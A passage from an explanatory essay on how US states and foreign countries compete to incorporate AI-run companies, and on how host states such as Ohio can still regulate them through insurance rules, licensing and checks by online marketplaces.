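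Delaware has a strong financial reason to protect its companies. In the mid-2020s it had about two million registered business entities and about one million residents. Taxes and fees from those entities brought in roughly $2 billion a year, nearly a third of the state's general revenue. That is about $2,000 per resident, whereas the same sum in California would be about $50 per resident. An ordinary LLC paid $300 a year, so a million new LLCs run by AI agents would have brought in another $300 million.

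Other states also want this money. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. As other companies considered leaving, Delaware changed its law in 2025 to give controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits. If AI-run companies became a large source of fees, Delaware would face similar pressure to relax the AIC's capital requirements.

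Countries compete in the same way, but some are less willing to accept foreign companies. German courts have traditionally applied the law of the place where a company has its real headquarters. In 2008 Germany's highest civil court treated a Swiss company run from Germany as a partnership, so its owners could be liable for its debts. European Union law prevents Germany from doing this to companies from other member states, but an Argentine automated company might not have that protection. A German court would first have to decide where the company's headquarters is if an AI runs it from several data centres.

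### What a host state can still control

A state has much more power over what an out-of-state company does within its borders than over how that company is organised. Ohio, for example, can tax the company's sales there, hold it liable for fires it causes, and require a licence for dangerous work. It can usually stop an unregistered company from suing in its courts. These rules mustn't discriminate against businesses from other states, but they can affect how those businesses operate elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though almost all the pork sold in California came from farms outside the state.

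Instead of banning AI managers, Ohio could require anyone who sells battery-powered lights there to hold $1 million in insurance and name a human responsible for safety. The rule would apply equally to Marta's AIC, an Argentine automated company and a shop run entirely by people. Marta would still have to comply if she incorporated in Delaware, unless she stopped selling to customers in Ohio.

The requirement would be harder to enforce against a seller with no property in the United States. If customers won $400,000 in an Ohio court, Delaware's courts would have to enforce the judgment, but Argentina's might not. Ohio could partly address this by making online marketplaces check sellers' insurance, since an AI-run company can change its place of incorporation in an afternoon but would find it much harder to do without Amazon. States already use marketplaces to collect tax from distant sellers,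 after the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that an online retailer could be required to collect sales tax in a state where it had no premises.
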